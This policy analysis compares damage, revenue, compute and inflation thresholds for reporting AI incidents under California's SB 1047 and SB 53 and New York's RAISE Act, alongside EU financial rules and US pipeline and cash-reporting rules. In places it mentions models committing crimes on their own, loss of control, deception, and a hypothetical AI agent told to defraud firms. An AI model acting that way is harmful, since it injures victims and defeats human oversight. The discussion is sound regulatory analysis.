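SB 1047's $500 million damage threshold was already in the bill when it was before the state senate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, the threshold applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to damage from crimes that a model commits on its own. By June 2024 the bill had added mass casualties as an alternative, along with other harms of comparable severity. No reason for choosing $500 million appears to be on record.

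The compute threshold has a better-documented origin. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), 10^26 operations was about ten times what developers had used for the most advanced models at the time. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It also wanted a way to raise the threshold later if models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless, partly to avoid overwhelming the new regulator. Senator Wiener carried the 10^26 figure into SB 53.

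SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the incident itself caused less than $500 million in damage. Such an incident could be a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. This gives some support to Wiener's claim that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though the state would still have had to show that the attack raised the risk of a critical harm.

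In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53's high threshold (100 people or $1 billion) "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". That explains why the numbers are high, but not why they are 100 and $1 billion. The committee also cited advice from the governor's expert working group to concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technologies. That advice is about which kinds of harm to cover, so it doesn't help in choosing between 50 deaths and 500.

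SB 53's threshold had dropped from 100 people to 50 by September 2, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of that version of the bill. No reason for the change appears to be on record. The committee left it out of its list of changes made since July to meet opponents' concerns, and unlike the changes on that list, it widens the law. Legislators had little time to discuss it. They amended the bill again on September 5, and both houses had passed the final text by September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking page.

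**From $100 million in revenue to $500 million.** The reasons for this change are on record but general. The committee first added a revenue test to spare small startups, and took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would cover, had published nine days before the hearing. The increase to $500 million was one of the concessions to opponents. At the September hearing, Wiener said he did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", according to CalMatters' transcript. Neither he nor the committee explained why the line should be at $500 million.

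Critics also objected that the revenue test could miss risky models from smaller developers. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, worried that malicious developers with less revenue would be "under the radar". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. They quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of a company. The final law partly addresses this concern by keeping lighter duties for smaller frontier developers.

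The change that most affected reporting was to the definition of a critical safety incident, not to either headline number. In the July text, a loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Theft of model weights counted without any harm, and deception counted without proof of increased catastrophic risk. By September legislators had removed all three of these broader criteria. For property damage, this raised the effective reporting threshold from any amount to more than $1 billion. Under the July wording, the Hugging Face attack would have been much easier to classify as reportable, although OpenAI could still have disputed that it had lost control.

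The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 applied to models that had cost at least $100 million to train, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it close to California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. The new text replaced the training-cost test with California's revenue test. No separate reason for preferring revenue appears to be on record.

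A training-cost test covers a well-funded laboratory before it has sold anything, whereas a revenue test exempts it from the heavier duties until a year after its sales pass $500 million. Revenue is easier to check because it is already in a company's accounts, while the cost of a training run depends on how the company prices its own chips.

### Several criteria instead of one number

A rule can also measure severity in several ways at once, with a moderate threshold for each. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms handle technology failures, works like this. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, its thresholds include:

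| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Geographic spread | Two or more EU member states |
| Financial impact | More than EUR 100,000 |

Most of these criteria are quick to measure. A bank can tell within a day or two how many clients an outage has affected, how long it has lasted and in which countries, while the full cost may take months to work out. The client criterion also adjusts to firm size. A firm with 5,000 clients meets it when a failure affects just over 500 of them, or 10%, while a bank with 10 million clients meets it at 100,000, or 1%.

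The money threshold, $100,000, is about a ten-thousandth of California's. If it were the only criterion, about 20,000 events a year would be reportable in the illustration above, with a = 1 and the same curve extended downwards. A rule with several criteria therefore has to state how many of them an incident must meet. If one were enough, a brief failure at a firm with clients in two countries could be reportable. Requiring all four would miss a theft that took an hour and cost millions. Requiring any two would avoid both results.

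Criteria like these, applied to AI, would cover events that California's law leaves out. The Hugging Face attack would meet at least two of them, because it lasted about two and a half days, well over 24 hours, and investigating it almost certainly cost more than EUR 100,000. Criteria written for AI might count the outside organisations whose systems an agent entered, the people whose data it reached and the hours it ran before anyone stopped it. A developer could find much of this in its own logs.

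Adding criteria also means more numbers to defend and keep up to date, and the criteria still favour harms that are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that where a rule-maker sets any threshold determines which harms get institutional attention, and that deaths and property damage fit thresholds more easily than diffuse or cumulative harm does. They rejected a standalone economic criterion in their own framework because it would leave out non-financial harm.

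### A low tier beneath a high one

A tiered rule sets two levels with different duties. Events above the high level require a public report and lead to an investigation, with large penalties for failing to report. Events between the two levels require only a short confidential report, and the regulator publishes totals without naming companies.

SB 53 attaches the duties of a low tier to a high threshold. Its short, confidential incident reports would suit hundreds of moderate events a year, but the law has no lower tier that requires companies to report moderate property damage.

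The cost of adding a low tier depends mostly on staff. In September 2025 California's Department of Justice, which was then going to receive the reports, estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review them, investigate and enforce the law. At two reports a year, that is $1 million a report. With a low tier at $10 million and a = 1, the illustration gives 200 reports a year. Eight people could read that many, about four a week, but could not investigate 2,000. New York will charge large developers to fund its oversight, so companies will bear more of the cost there.

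Low-tier reports would also help a regulator estimate how often the worst events will happen. If it received 200 reports a year of losses above $10 million, and 20 were above $100 million, it could infer that a is about 1 and expect roughly two events a year above $1 billion. This inference holds only if large events arise in the same way as small ones. A pandemic caused with a model's help would have little in common with a run of data breaches, so the breaches would be poor evidence of its likelihood.

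Legislators came close to adopting a different kind of lower tier. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring a developer to notify the attorney general when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds that the developer had set for itself. That would have produced a report before any harm occurred. The committee's September summary of the bill no longer included the requirement.

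Industry groups have raised several objections to reporting duties, and a lower tier would sharpen most of them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and said a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. SB 53 now lets a developer amend its report and ties the size of a fine to the severity of the violation. A correction period and much smaller fines would be sensible for a low tier, because a company will make more mistakes when it files more reports.

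If a missing report can bring a fine and an unnecessary one carries no penalty, lawyers will advise companies to report everything, which would create the alert overload that Sidhu and colleagues warn about. Numerical criteria reduce the problem because companies can use them to check when they do not have to report. A regulator could also accept a monthly count of the most minor events instead of individual reports.

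The trade groups warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the information companies send to the state could help criminals and foreign adversaries. They were writing about summaries of internal risk assessments, but the concern is stronger for a low tier, since hundreds of reports about recent weaknesses would be an attractive target. The regulator could at first ask only for the event's date, type and rough size, and collect technical details after the developer has fixed the flaw.

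## Deciding what counts towards the total

Two rules with the same threshold can cover very different events if they add up losses differently. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to carry out 40 linked frauds over ten months. In each one, the model impersonates a senior manager to get an employee to transfer $30 million. The losses total $1.2 billion, so they exceed a $1 billion threshold only if the rule adds them together.

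| Counting rule | Total | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Each fraud counts separately | $30 million | No |
| All 40 count together | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Together, minus the fifth of the money that banks recover | $960 million | No |
| Together, but only those within one six-month period, at four a month | $720 million | No |
| Together, leaving out ten in which the model's help was minor | $900 million | No |
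| Only the developer's own losses count | $0 | No |

To cover these frauds while counting each one separately, a legislature would have to set the threshold below $30 million, about 3% of California's figure.

### Whose losses count

US pipeline companies add up damage to their own property and to everyone else's. The EU's DORA rules for financial firms are narrower. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a firm counts only costs and losses it has incurred itself. It includes customers' losses when it has to compensate them or is liable for stolen funds. It does not subtract money it later recovers.

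SB 53 does not limit who owns the property or where it is, so losses in Singapore count as much as losses in San Francisco. The Act does not mention recoveries, so the $960 million case in the table is open to argument.

AI models mostly harm people other than their developers, so a rule that counted only the developer's losses would miss nearly all the harm. Counting everyone's losses is the better choice for an AI law, provided that developers may rely on estimates from insurers, police and victims. Developers need these estimates because they rarely see other people's losses, whereas a bank can work out its own from its accounts.

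### Which costs count: the pipeline dispute

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates US pipelines, has tried twice since July 2025 to change which costs count towards its reporting threshold.

A gas leak under a city street might cause damage that costs $90,000 to repair. The company also pays $15,000 for permits and $70,000 to dig up and relay pavement that the leak did not harm. If everything counts, the total is $175,000, which is above the 2025 reporting threshold of $149,700. Without the permits and pavement, the total is $90,000, and the company has to report the leak only if it meets some other criterion, such as an injury.

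Leaving out costs has the same effect as raising the threshold. If a rule counts only a share, s, of an event's total cost, the event becomes reportable when its total cost reaches T/s instead of T. Here s is 90/175, or about 0.51, so a leak with the same mix of costs would have to cost about $291,000 in total before the company had to report it.

In a 2021 resolution, state pipeline regulators asked PHMSA to look at such costs. PHMSA proposed excluding them for gas lines in 2023. The full proposal drew about 43,000 comments, and PHMSA said nobody objected to that part. On July 1, 2025, it issued the change as a direct final rule, a fast procedure for changes an agency expects nobody to oppose.

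The rule in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) excluded from the total the cost of permits and of removing and replacing other people's infrastructure that the release had not damaged. For pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, it also excluded the value of the lost product and raised the dollar threshold from $50,000 to the $149,700 already in force for gas. Companies would still enter permit and pavement costs on the form when reporting an event, but those costs would not determine whether they had to report it.

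PHMSA received four comments, from two opposite directions:

- **Pipeline companies** objected to a mismatch. The American Petroleum Institute and the Liquid Energy Pipeline Association, writing jointly, and the pipeline company Enbridge pointed out that PHMSA had changed the test for the written report due within 30 days but not the test for the immediate call to the National Response Center, the federal emergency line. A company could have had to phone in a spill that it did not have to report in writing.
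- **Safety and environmental groups** objected to the procedure and to the loss of data. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a nonprofit watchdog, and the Environmental Defense Fund argued that fewer reports would make PHMSA's database less useful, particularly for spotting trends, and would weaken public oversight. The Trust added that the criteria already filtered out many large and potentially dangerous events.

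The Trust was also worried about PHMSA's initiatives as a whole. Stephen Barlas reported in the trade press in October 2025 that the Trust thought they could be the broadest since the federal pipeline safety code began in 1970.

Because the rule drew adverse comments, it could not take effect under the fast procedure. PHMSA withdrew it on October 2, 2025, a week before its effective date, in a notice also titled *Pipeline Safety* (2025). It proposed the changes again on April 24, 2026, this time with a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, and took comments until June 23.

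PHMSA's proposal, *Pipeline Safety* (2026), corrects the mismatch, which the agency said it had not intended. PHMSA rejected the argument about lost data because releases from liquid lines that cause a fire, an explosion, a death or a hospital stay would remain reportable, as would most spills of five gallons or more. It also argued that a fixed dollar figure disrupts trend analysis more than an adjusted one, because inflation keeps changing which events count. Anyone could work out the value of lost product from the volume spilled and published prices.

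PHMSA estimates that the effect is small. In 2025 it found 57 accidents on liquid lines between 2010 and 2024 that would no longer have been reportable, and estimated that it would lose 3 to 3.5 reports a year. In 2026 it raised this to about five a year, out of more than 370. The average release in those cases was under four gallons. The total saving to companies is also small, at $5,235 a year.

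On these figures, the groups seem to have overstated the risk of losing valuable data on liquid lines, but the 2025 count covered only accidents with damage between the old and new dollar thresholds. It therefore measures the effect of raising the threshold, not of the new counting rule. PHMSA gave no estimate for gas lines, although it had noted that gas distribution lines are more likely to run under pavement. The proposal therefore doesn't show how many gas leaks would drop out of the records because paving no longer counts.

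The mismatch that the pipeline companies found could easily recur in AI law. It did not arise for gas lines, because the rules on emergency calls and written reports use the same definition of an incident. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately for incident reporting and for whistleblower protection, and each definition has its own exclusion of lost equity. If legislators changed one and forgot the other, the two parts of the law would use different totals.

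### Property damage and lost equity in SB 53

California's SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property", which leaves out many of the costs that DORA lists.

| Cost of an attack | DORA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | Counts if the firm is liable for it | Counts |
| Replacing damaged equipment | Counts | Counts |
| Lost revenue | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Overtime, lawyers and forensic investigators | Counts | Unclear |
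| Security upgrades afterwards | Does not count | Probably does not count |
| Fall in the value of shares | Not on the list | Does not count |

The entries marked "probably" and "unclear" are interpretations of a short text that does not list which costs count. It is also unclear whether copying data is a loss of property when the owner still has the original.

An attack that closed a country's card payments for two days might destroy little property but cost shops billions in lost sales. If property damage made up a fifth of the total cost of a typical attack, California's $1 billion threshold would correspond to a total cost of $5 billion. With an exponent of 1, the two reports a year in the earlier illustration would fall to one every two and a half years.

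The equity exclusion matters most when a company's value is mainly its reputation. If hackers stole $300 million from an online bank worth $3 billion and the bank then collapsed, only the $300 million and any other lost property would count. There is a good case for the exclusion, because a fall in share price after an attack partly reflects the stolen money, and counting both would count some losses twice. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so a bad week on the stock market could make a minor incident count as a catastrophe. The case for leaving out lost revenue is weaker, because a business can estimate from earlier weeks what it would have earned.

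New York made the same choices. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes a definition with the same wording on property and on a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also has a separate section headed "Loss of equity".

### One event or several

On the plain reading of SB 53's phrase "a single incident", the gang committed 40 incidents of $30 million each. A developer that knew about all 40 would not have to report any of them under the clause on harm from a catastrophic risk.

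A prosecutor could argue that the frauds were one incident. The definition refers to a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can last for months, especially if one gang ran every fraud from the same account. The Legislature also directed courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer would reply that the word "single" must exclude something, and that events with different victims, dates and transfers are normally separate. The developer's reading is closer to the text.

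DORA has an explicit rule for this. A firm must treat several smaller incidents as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- They occurred at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the test for a major incident. That test requires an effect on critical services, plus either a malicious break-in or at least two of the numerical and other thresholds.

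Suppose a faulty update causes three outages in a bank's payment service between January and April. Each affects a different 4% of clients and costs EUR 40,000. None reaches the thresholds of 10% of clients and EUR 100,000. Together they affect 12% and cost EUR 120,000, so the bank has to report one major incident.

The European Commission explained that repeated incidents with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, even when each is minor. All but the smallest firms have to check for them every month. Firms report these incidents in aggregated form, under a rule reproduced in *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), a page from the Swedish consultancy Springflod. The EU has also adopted nearly the same three conditions in cybersecurity rules outside finance, as Springflod's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) shows.

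DORA's rule would probably combine the 40 frauds, but its six-month condition can be read in two ways. If it requires only that at least two of the events fall within six months, all 40 count and the total is $1.2 billion. If only losses within one six-month period count, the total is $720 million. An AI law that borrowed the rule should specify which reading applies.

### What thousands of users have in common

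A bank looking for a root cause examines its own systems and suppliers, but an AI developer has to compare the actions of people whose only connection is the model. Thousands of uncoordinated users made the sexualised images with Grok, for example, and none of them caused all of the harm.

Gomez and colleagues let assessors group incidents by three kinds of shared root cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. Whether the 40 frauds are added together would depend on which kind the assessor chose. A technical cause might be a flaw in the model's filters that every fraud exploited. If the filters worked as designed and the gang asked for ordinary-looking emails, the frauds would have no technical cause in common. A shared capability, such as skill at imitating a person's writing, would link them. But it would also link them to every other fraud in the world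 that used the same skill, and the losses from a popular model would eventually pass any fixed sum.

A harm trigger would work better with a narrower test that combines events if the same people carried them out, or if they exploited the same flaw and one correction by the developer would have stopped them all. The 40 frauds meet the first condition. The Grok images could meet the second, because one change to the image feature could have blocked most of them. Harm that follows from a model's general abilities fits better under tolerance-based monitoring.

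A single company may also lack the evidence to see that its incidents belong to a larger total. If the gang had used three companies' models for 14, 13 and 13 of the frauds, one company would have seen losses of $420 million and the other two $390 million each, all below $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers could share anonymised data to find such patterns, but that would not always be enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns that the paper studies, and the developers' own records would not have revealed the pattern. A regulator therefore needs the power to combine reports itself, which it can do only if companies report the smaller incidents.

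### The model's share of the blame

Most serious harm has several causes, so regulators have to decide how much of it to attribute to the regulated activity. PHMSA's older instructions defined "secondary ignition" as a gas fire with a cause unrelated to the gas facilities, such as an electrical fault or arson. Under the current rule (PHMSA, 2021), gas distribution companies should not report such a fire unless the damage to the pipeline facilities themselves reaches the dollar threshold. If faulty wiring burns down a $2 million house and the fire destroys a gas meter, only the damage to the meter counts towards the threshold.

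Under SB 53, the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and if it does, the whole loss counts. A $1.2 billion theft therefore counts in full whether the model did a fifth of the work or nearly all of it. Under a proportional rule, a model that did a fifth of the work would account for $240 million, and its developer would have nothing to report. Proportional shares would be fairer for compensation, but they are a poor basis for reporting, because a company would have to work out the model's share, the hardest question in the investigation, before it knew whether it had to report.

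The Act does not define "materially". A common legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues found this impossible to answer for individual interactions in the Grok and psychological-harm cases. Their own criteria let assessors record how confident they are that AI was a cause. This suits a report better than a yes-or-no answer because a regulator can follow up an uncertain case.

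SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. Without that condition, each developer could have claimed the exclusion by pointing to other developers' models.

Human involvement can also take a case outside SB 53 altogether. Theft by false pretences counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the gang chose the victims and approved each message, the 40 frauds would probably fall outside the definition, even with combined losses of $1.2 billion. If the gang instead gave an AI agent a bank account and a general instruction to defraud companies, the same losses could count.

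### When the estimate is final

The size of a loss is rarely settled when a report is due. Suppose the property destroyed by a cyberattack is estimated at $700 million after two weeks, $1.1 billion after three months, and $950 million after two years, when insurers have examined the claims. The attack would be below the threshold at first, then above it, then below it again.

Under DORA, a firm calculates its losses from the data available when it reports, and must estimate whatever it cannot determine. It estimates the number of affected clients from comparable earlier periods, and it estimates an incident's duration if it does not know when the incident will end. Pipeline companies and US railroads also work from estimated damage.

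SB 53 has no such rule. It does not require a developer to estimate losses, update an estimate, or look for losses it has not heard about. In the example, a developer could wait until the $1.1 billion figure was firm, and by then insurers might already be arguing for a lower one.

Combining events makes the timing worse. Even under a rule that added the 40 frauds together, the total would not pass $1 billion until the 34th fraud, in the ninth month, so the regulator would hear of the gang when it had only six left to commit.

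A rule can avoid most of this by requiring a report as soon as the upper end of a reasonable estimate passes the threshold, with an updated figure after 90 days and a final one after a year. The duty to report should remain even if the estimate later falls, because otherwise companies would have a reason to delay reporting until it did.

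## How inflation changes a fixed dollar threshold

A dollar threshold that stays the same while prices rise covers smaller and smaller events. Suppose repairing a burst gas pipe cost $40,000 in 1984. By 2019 prices were about 2.44 times as high, so the same repair cost about $97,600. Under a $50,000 threshold, a company would have to report this damage in 2019 but not in 1984. The regulator would count more incidents even though the pipes were no more dangerous.

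The real value of a threshold is what it is worth in the prices of the year when the rule-maker set it:

R = T / (1 + i)^t

- **R** is the real value.
- **T** is the threshold written in the rule.
- **i** is the average yearly inflation rate.
- **t** is the number of years since the rule-maker set the threshold.

Where a price index exists, it is simpler to divide T by the factor by which prices have risen. Prices rose by a factor of 2.44 between 1984 and 2019, so the $50,000 threshold in 2019 was worth 50,000/2.44, or about $20,500, in 1984 dollars.

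Inflation's effect on the number of reports depends on how common small losses are. Under the power law used earlier to set a threshold, the number of reports is multiplied by the price ratio raised to the power a. If prices rise 2.44-fold, there are 2.44 times as many reports if a = 1, and about 1.7 times as many if a = 0.6. This assumes that damage is the only reason to report and that repair costs rise in line with other prices, neither of which is quite true of pipelines.

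### The gas pipeline threshold since 1970

The US gas pipeline threshold stayed at $50,000 for almost 37 years. PHMSA's *Pipeline Facility Incident Report Criteria History* (2021) and the agency's later notices give this sequence:

| In force from | Damage threshold | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $5,000 | Companies also reported leaks that ignited or put part of a transmission line out of service |
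| 1984 | $50,000 | Those two criteria ended; the cost of lost gas counted towards the total |
| After a rule of November 2010 | $50,000 | Lost gas stopped counting; an unintended loss of 3 million cubic feet became reportable in itself |
| March 2021 | $122,000 | Yearly adjustment for inflation began |
| July 2022 | $129,300 | |
| July 2023 | $139,700 | |
| July 2024 | $145,400 | |
| July 2025 | $149,700 | |
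| July 2026 | $153,600 | |

PHMSA chose $122,000 because consumer prices had risen 2.44-fold between 1984 and 2019. It described the 1984 threshold as excluding the cost of lost gas, but its own history of the criteria shows that this cost counted until the 2010 rule. The old and new thresholds therefore cover slightly different costs. A leak that did $110,000 of damage and lost $20,000 of gas would have exceeded $122,000 under the 1984 counting rule, but does not under the current one.

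The choice of 1984 as the starting point also mattered, because the threshold had risen tenfold that year, while consumer prices had risen only about 2.7-fold since 1970. Adjusted for inflation, the original $5,000 would have been about $33,000 in 2019, so the $50,000 threshold was still looser than the original after 35 years without adjustment. An agency that says it is restoring a threshold's original value therefore needs to specify the base year.

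The same question arises for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, whose threshold was still $50,000 in April 2026. PHMSA set that figure in 1994, ten years after it set the one for gas. Consumer prices rose about 2.1-fold from 1994 to 2024, which would bring $50,000 to about $106,000. About $44,000 of the proposed increase to $149,700 is therefore a rise in real terms.

### How the yearly adjustment works

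Each year PHMSA multiplies the previous gas threshold by the change in the Consumer Price Index, the government's measure of prices paid by urban consumers:

T_r = T_p × (CPI_r / CPI_p)

T_r is the new threshold and T_p the previous one. CPI_r is the average index for the latest complete calendar year, and CPI_p is the average for the year behind the previous threshold. PHMSA's *Gas Property Damage Reporting Threshold* (2025) gives the figures for that July's step:

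$145,400 × (313.7 / 304.7) = $149,695

PHMSA rounds to the nearest hundred dollars, which gives $149,700. The new figure takes effect on July 1 and applies for a year.

The largest increase so far came in 2023. According to PHMSA's notice for that year, the index had risen from 271.0 to 292.7, so the threshold rose 8%, from $129,300 to $139,700. The threshold still lags prices, because the figure that applies until June 2026 is based on average prices in 2024. At ordinary rates of inflation, that leaves it a few per cent too low.

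Consumer prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of repairing a buried gas pipe. Gas industry groups argued in 2020 that even a $122,000 threshold would cover more minor events than the $50,000 threshold had in 1984, because repairs had become much more expensive. The pipeline company TC Energy asked for a threshold of $250,000. PHMSA refused because the company had not shown that this figure represented repair costs across the industry, and because raising the threshold by more than inflation would make trends harder to follow.

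### What the pipeline records show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an early case of this distortion in *Natural Gas Pipeline Safety* (2006). The report examined the years when the value of lost gas still counted towards the $50,000 threshold. Natural gas prices rose by about 179% between 1999 and 2005, so the size of leak needed for the gas alone to reach the threshold fell from about 16.1 million cubic feet to 5.8 million. In 2005, companies reported 183 incidents on gas transmission lines, the large pipelines that carry gas over long distances. At 1999 gas prices, companies would have reported about 27 fewer, so the price rise added about 17% to the count.

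PHMSA responded by measuring lost gas by volume instead of dollar value. A threshold of 3 million cubic feet is the same amount of gas whatever the price. It was also stricter than the old test, since that much gas was worth only about $26,000 at 2005 prices.

The best evidence on the effect of the whole freeze is PHMSA's estimate from 2021, when it raised the threshold. It expected the change to cut gas incident reports by 42 a year, to 259. On those figures, the frozen threshold had inflated the count by about 16%, far less than the 144% that the power law predicts if a = 1. Most of the difference probably comes from the other reporting criteria, because a leak that puts someone in hospital or releases 3 million cubic feet is reportable whatever it costs.

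Inflation matters far more for reports that depend on dollars alone. Southwest, a gas company that supported the change, checked the reports it had filed since 2010 only because damage exceeded $50,000. Just 9% of them would have met the $122,000 threshold. The $50,000 threshold had therefore produced about 11 times as many of these reports as the $122,000 threshold would have, many more than even a = 1 would predict. This is one company's count, but it suggests that routine repairs often cost between the two figures.

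PHMSA had been correcting for inflation in its statistics long before it changed the rule. It separately counts "significant" incidents, which include those with deaths, hospital stays, larger liquid spills, or total costs of at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars. The figures in PHMSA's *Significant Pipeline Incidents*, a 2008 page, give these yearly averages:

| Type of pipeline | 1988–1992 | 2003–2007 |
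|---|---|---|
| Hazardous liquid | 156 | 119 |
| Gas transmission | 39 | 79 |
| Gas distribution | 84 | 99 |
| All, including gas gathering lines | 283 | 308 |

The total rose by only 9%, but the count for gas transmission lines doubled even after the correction for inflation. Some of that increase may be a real rise in accidents, and some may reflect repair costs that grew faster than the index PHMSA used.

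Raising the threshold can also distort trends. PHMSA's *Pipeline Incident 20 Year Trends* warns that changes to the reporting rules have caused "large shifts" in the trend line for all reported incidents. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a watchdog group, objected in 2020 that fewer reports could mislead the public into thinking safety had improved. PHMSA replied then, and again in 2026, that leaving the threshold unchanged distorts trends more.

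PHMSA was right about the raw count, but its own statistics weaken the argument for raising the threshold. Analysts can remove small incidents from a database by adjusting for prices, as PHMSA did, but they cannot recover incidents that companies never reported. The remaining benefit is less paperwork, which PHMSA estimated at 12 hours a report, or 504 hours a year for the whole industry, about a quarter of one employee's working year.

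### The $10,000 cash report

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Congress authorised these currency transaction reports in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the Treasury set the amount by regulation in 1972 and has not changed the general figure since. Consumer prices rose about 7.5-fold between 1972 and 2024, so the original threshold would be about $75,000 in 2024 prices. Financial institutions now file around 20 million of the reports a year. If cash transactions followed the power law with a = 1, raising the threshold to $75,000 would cut that to about 2.7 million.

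Banks and others who want a higher figure argue that the reports no longer pick out unusual transactions. In 1972, $10,000 could buy several new cars, whereas today it may be a busy restaurant's takings for a few days. Staff have to identify the customer and complete a report each time, though nearly all of the customers are doing nothing wrong. So many ordinary reports can also make the few that matter harder to find. If the threshold were raised, banks would still have to report suspicious transactions below it, so investigators would keep the reports in which someone had noticed a problem.

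Law enforcement agencies reply that much of the reports' value comes from not requiring anyone to be suspicious. A report exists even if the teller noticed nothing or was helping the criminal. Investigators search the records by name, sometimes years later, to connect a suspect with an account or a business, so nobody can tell at filing which reports will be useful. Drug dealers and traffickers often handle sums far below $75,000. People also pay for less in cash than they did in 1972, so a $10,000 cash deposit may still be unusual despite inflation. Electronic filing has also made each report cheaper.

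The point about cash is the strongest of these for anyone setting a threshold, because a sum's buying power is different from its value as a warning. The inflation formula measures only buying power. To decide whether $10,000 is too low, the Treasury would need to know how often reports of sums between $10,000 and $75,000 have helped an investigation, and whether other records would have supplied the same information.

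Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the department may raise longstanding bank reporting thresholds and take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according to the payments news site PYMNTS in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Meanwhile, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026), published the same month, describes a much lower threshold near the Mexican border. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, is requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Limiting the lower threshold to certain places and businesses gives investigators reports of small transactions where they most want them, without adding millions of reports from elsewhere.

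The Treasury can do either by regulation, because Congress let the department set the amount. The department has had that power for more than 50 years without adjusting the general figure, so allowing an agency to update a number does not ensure that it will.

### What inflation will do to California's $1 billion

SB 53 has no price formula for its $1 billion damage threshold. The table applies the real-value formula to it.

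| Average inflation | Real value after 10 years | Real value after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820 million | $610 million |
| 3% | $744 million | $478 million |
| 5% | $614 million | $295 million |

At 3% inflation and a = 1, the two reports a year in the earlier illustration would become about 2.7 after ten years and 4.2 after 25. The ten-year change would be too small to distinguish from chance. The same inflation would reduce the real value of the law's $500 million revenue test for large developers to about $372 million after ten years, so the test would gradually cover smaller companies.

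Inflation lowers the real value of the harm trigger's property threshold but leaves its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries unchanged. In 2025 the law treated $1 billion of property damage as equivalent to 50 deaths or serious injuries, which works out to $20 million a person. After 25 years of 3% inflation, that $20 million would be worth less than $10 million in 2025 prices. Legislators may never have intended to set such a ratio, but inflation would halve its real value even if they never amended the law.

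Inflation is nevertheless a small problem for AI law compared with the others. With a = 1, 3% inflation would take about 23 years to double the number of reports. The number would double in one year if people used AI twice as much and each use carried the same risk. SB 53 excludes costs other than property damage, which could raise its effective threshold fivefold, and 3% inflation would take about 54 years to offset that. Training methods also improve much faster than prices rise, so the numbers that define a frontier model will go out of date long before the $1 billion threshold does.

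Inflation may even help in California's case, because it lowers the real value of a threshold that is too high to give the state a regular supply of reports. But the decline is very slow, and at 3% inflation a year the real value would take about 78 years to fall to $100 million. Adding a price formula to SB 53 now would stop the decline and hold the threshold's real value at a level for which no calculation is on record. Legislators should therefore settle on a level they can defend before they index it.

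## How technical progress changes a computing-power threshold

At 3% inflation, the number of reports under California's $1 billion threshold would take about 23 years to double. The law's other main threshold, 10^26 training operations, goes out of date much faster. If the best current estimate of progress in training methods is right, a developer needs only 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match what took 10^26 a year earlier. Chips also get cheaper, so companies with modest aims will eventually train ordinary models above the threshold. A fixed compute threshold therefore eventually covers models that pose little danger and misses some very dangerous ones.

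### Why laws count operations

Legislators use training compute because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test. The total is the product of four numbers:

C = n × s × u × t

- **n** is the number of chips.
- **s** is the number of operations each chip can perform in a second.
- **u** is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice.
- **t** is the length of the run in seconds.

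Suppose a company plans to use 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to reach 40% of that speed. Together the chips would perform 10^19 operations a second and pass a total of 10^26 after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

Outsiders can check the figure if they know the model's size and how much text the developer used. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or fragment of a word. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, lists the same figure.

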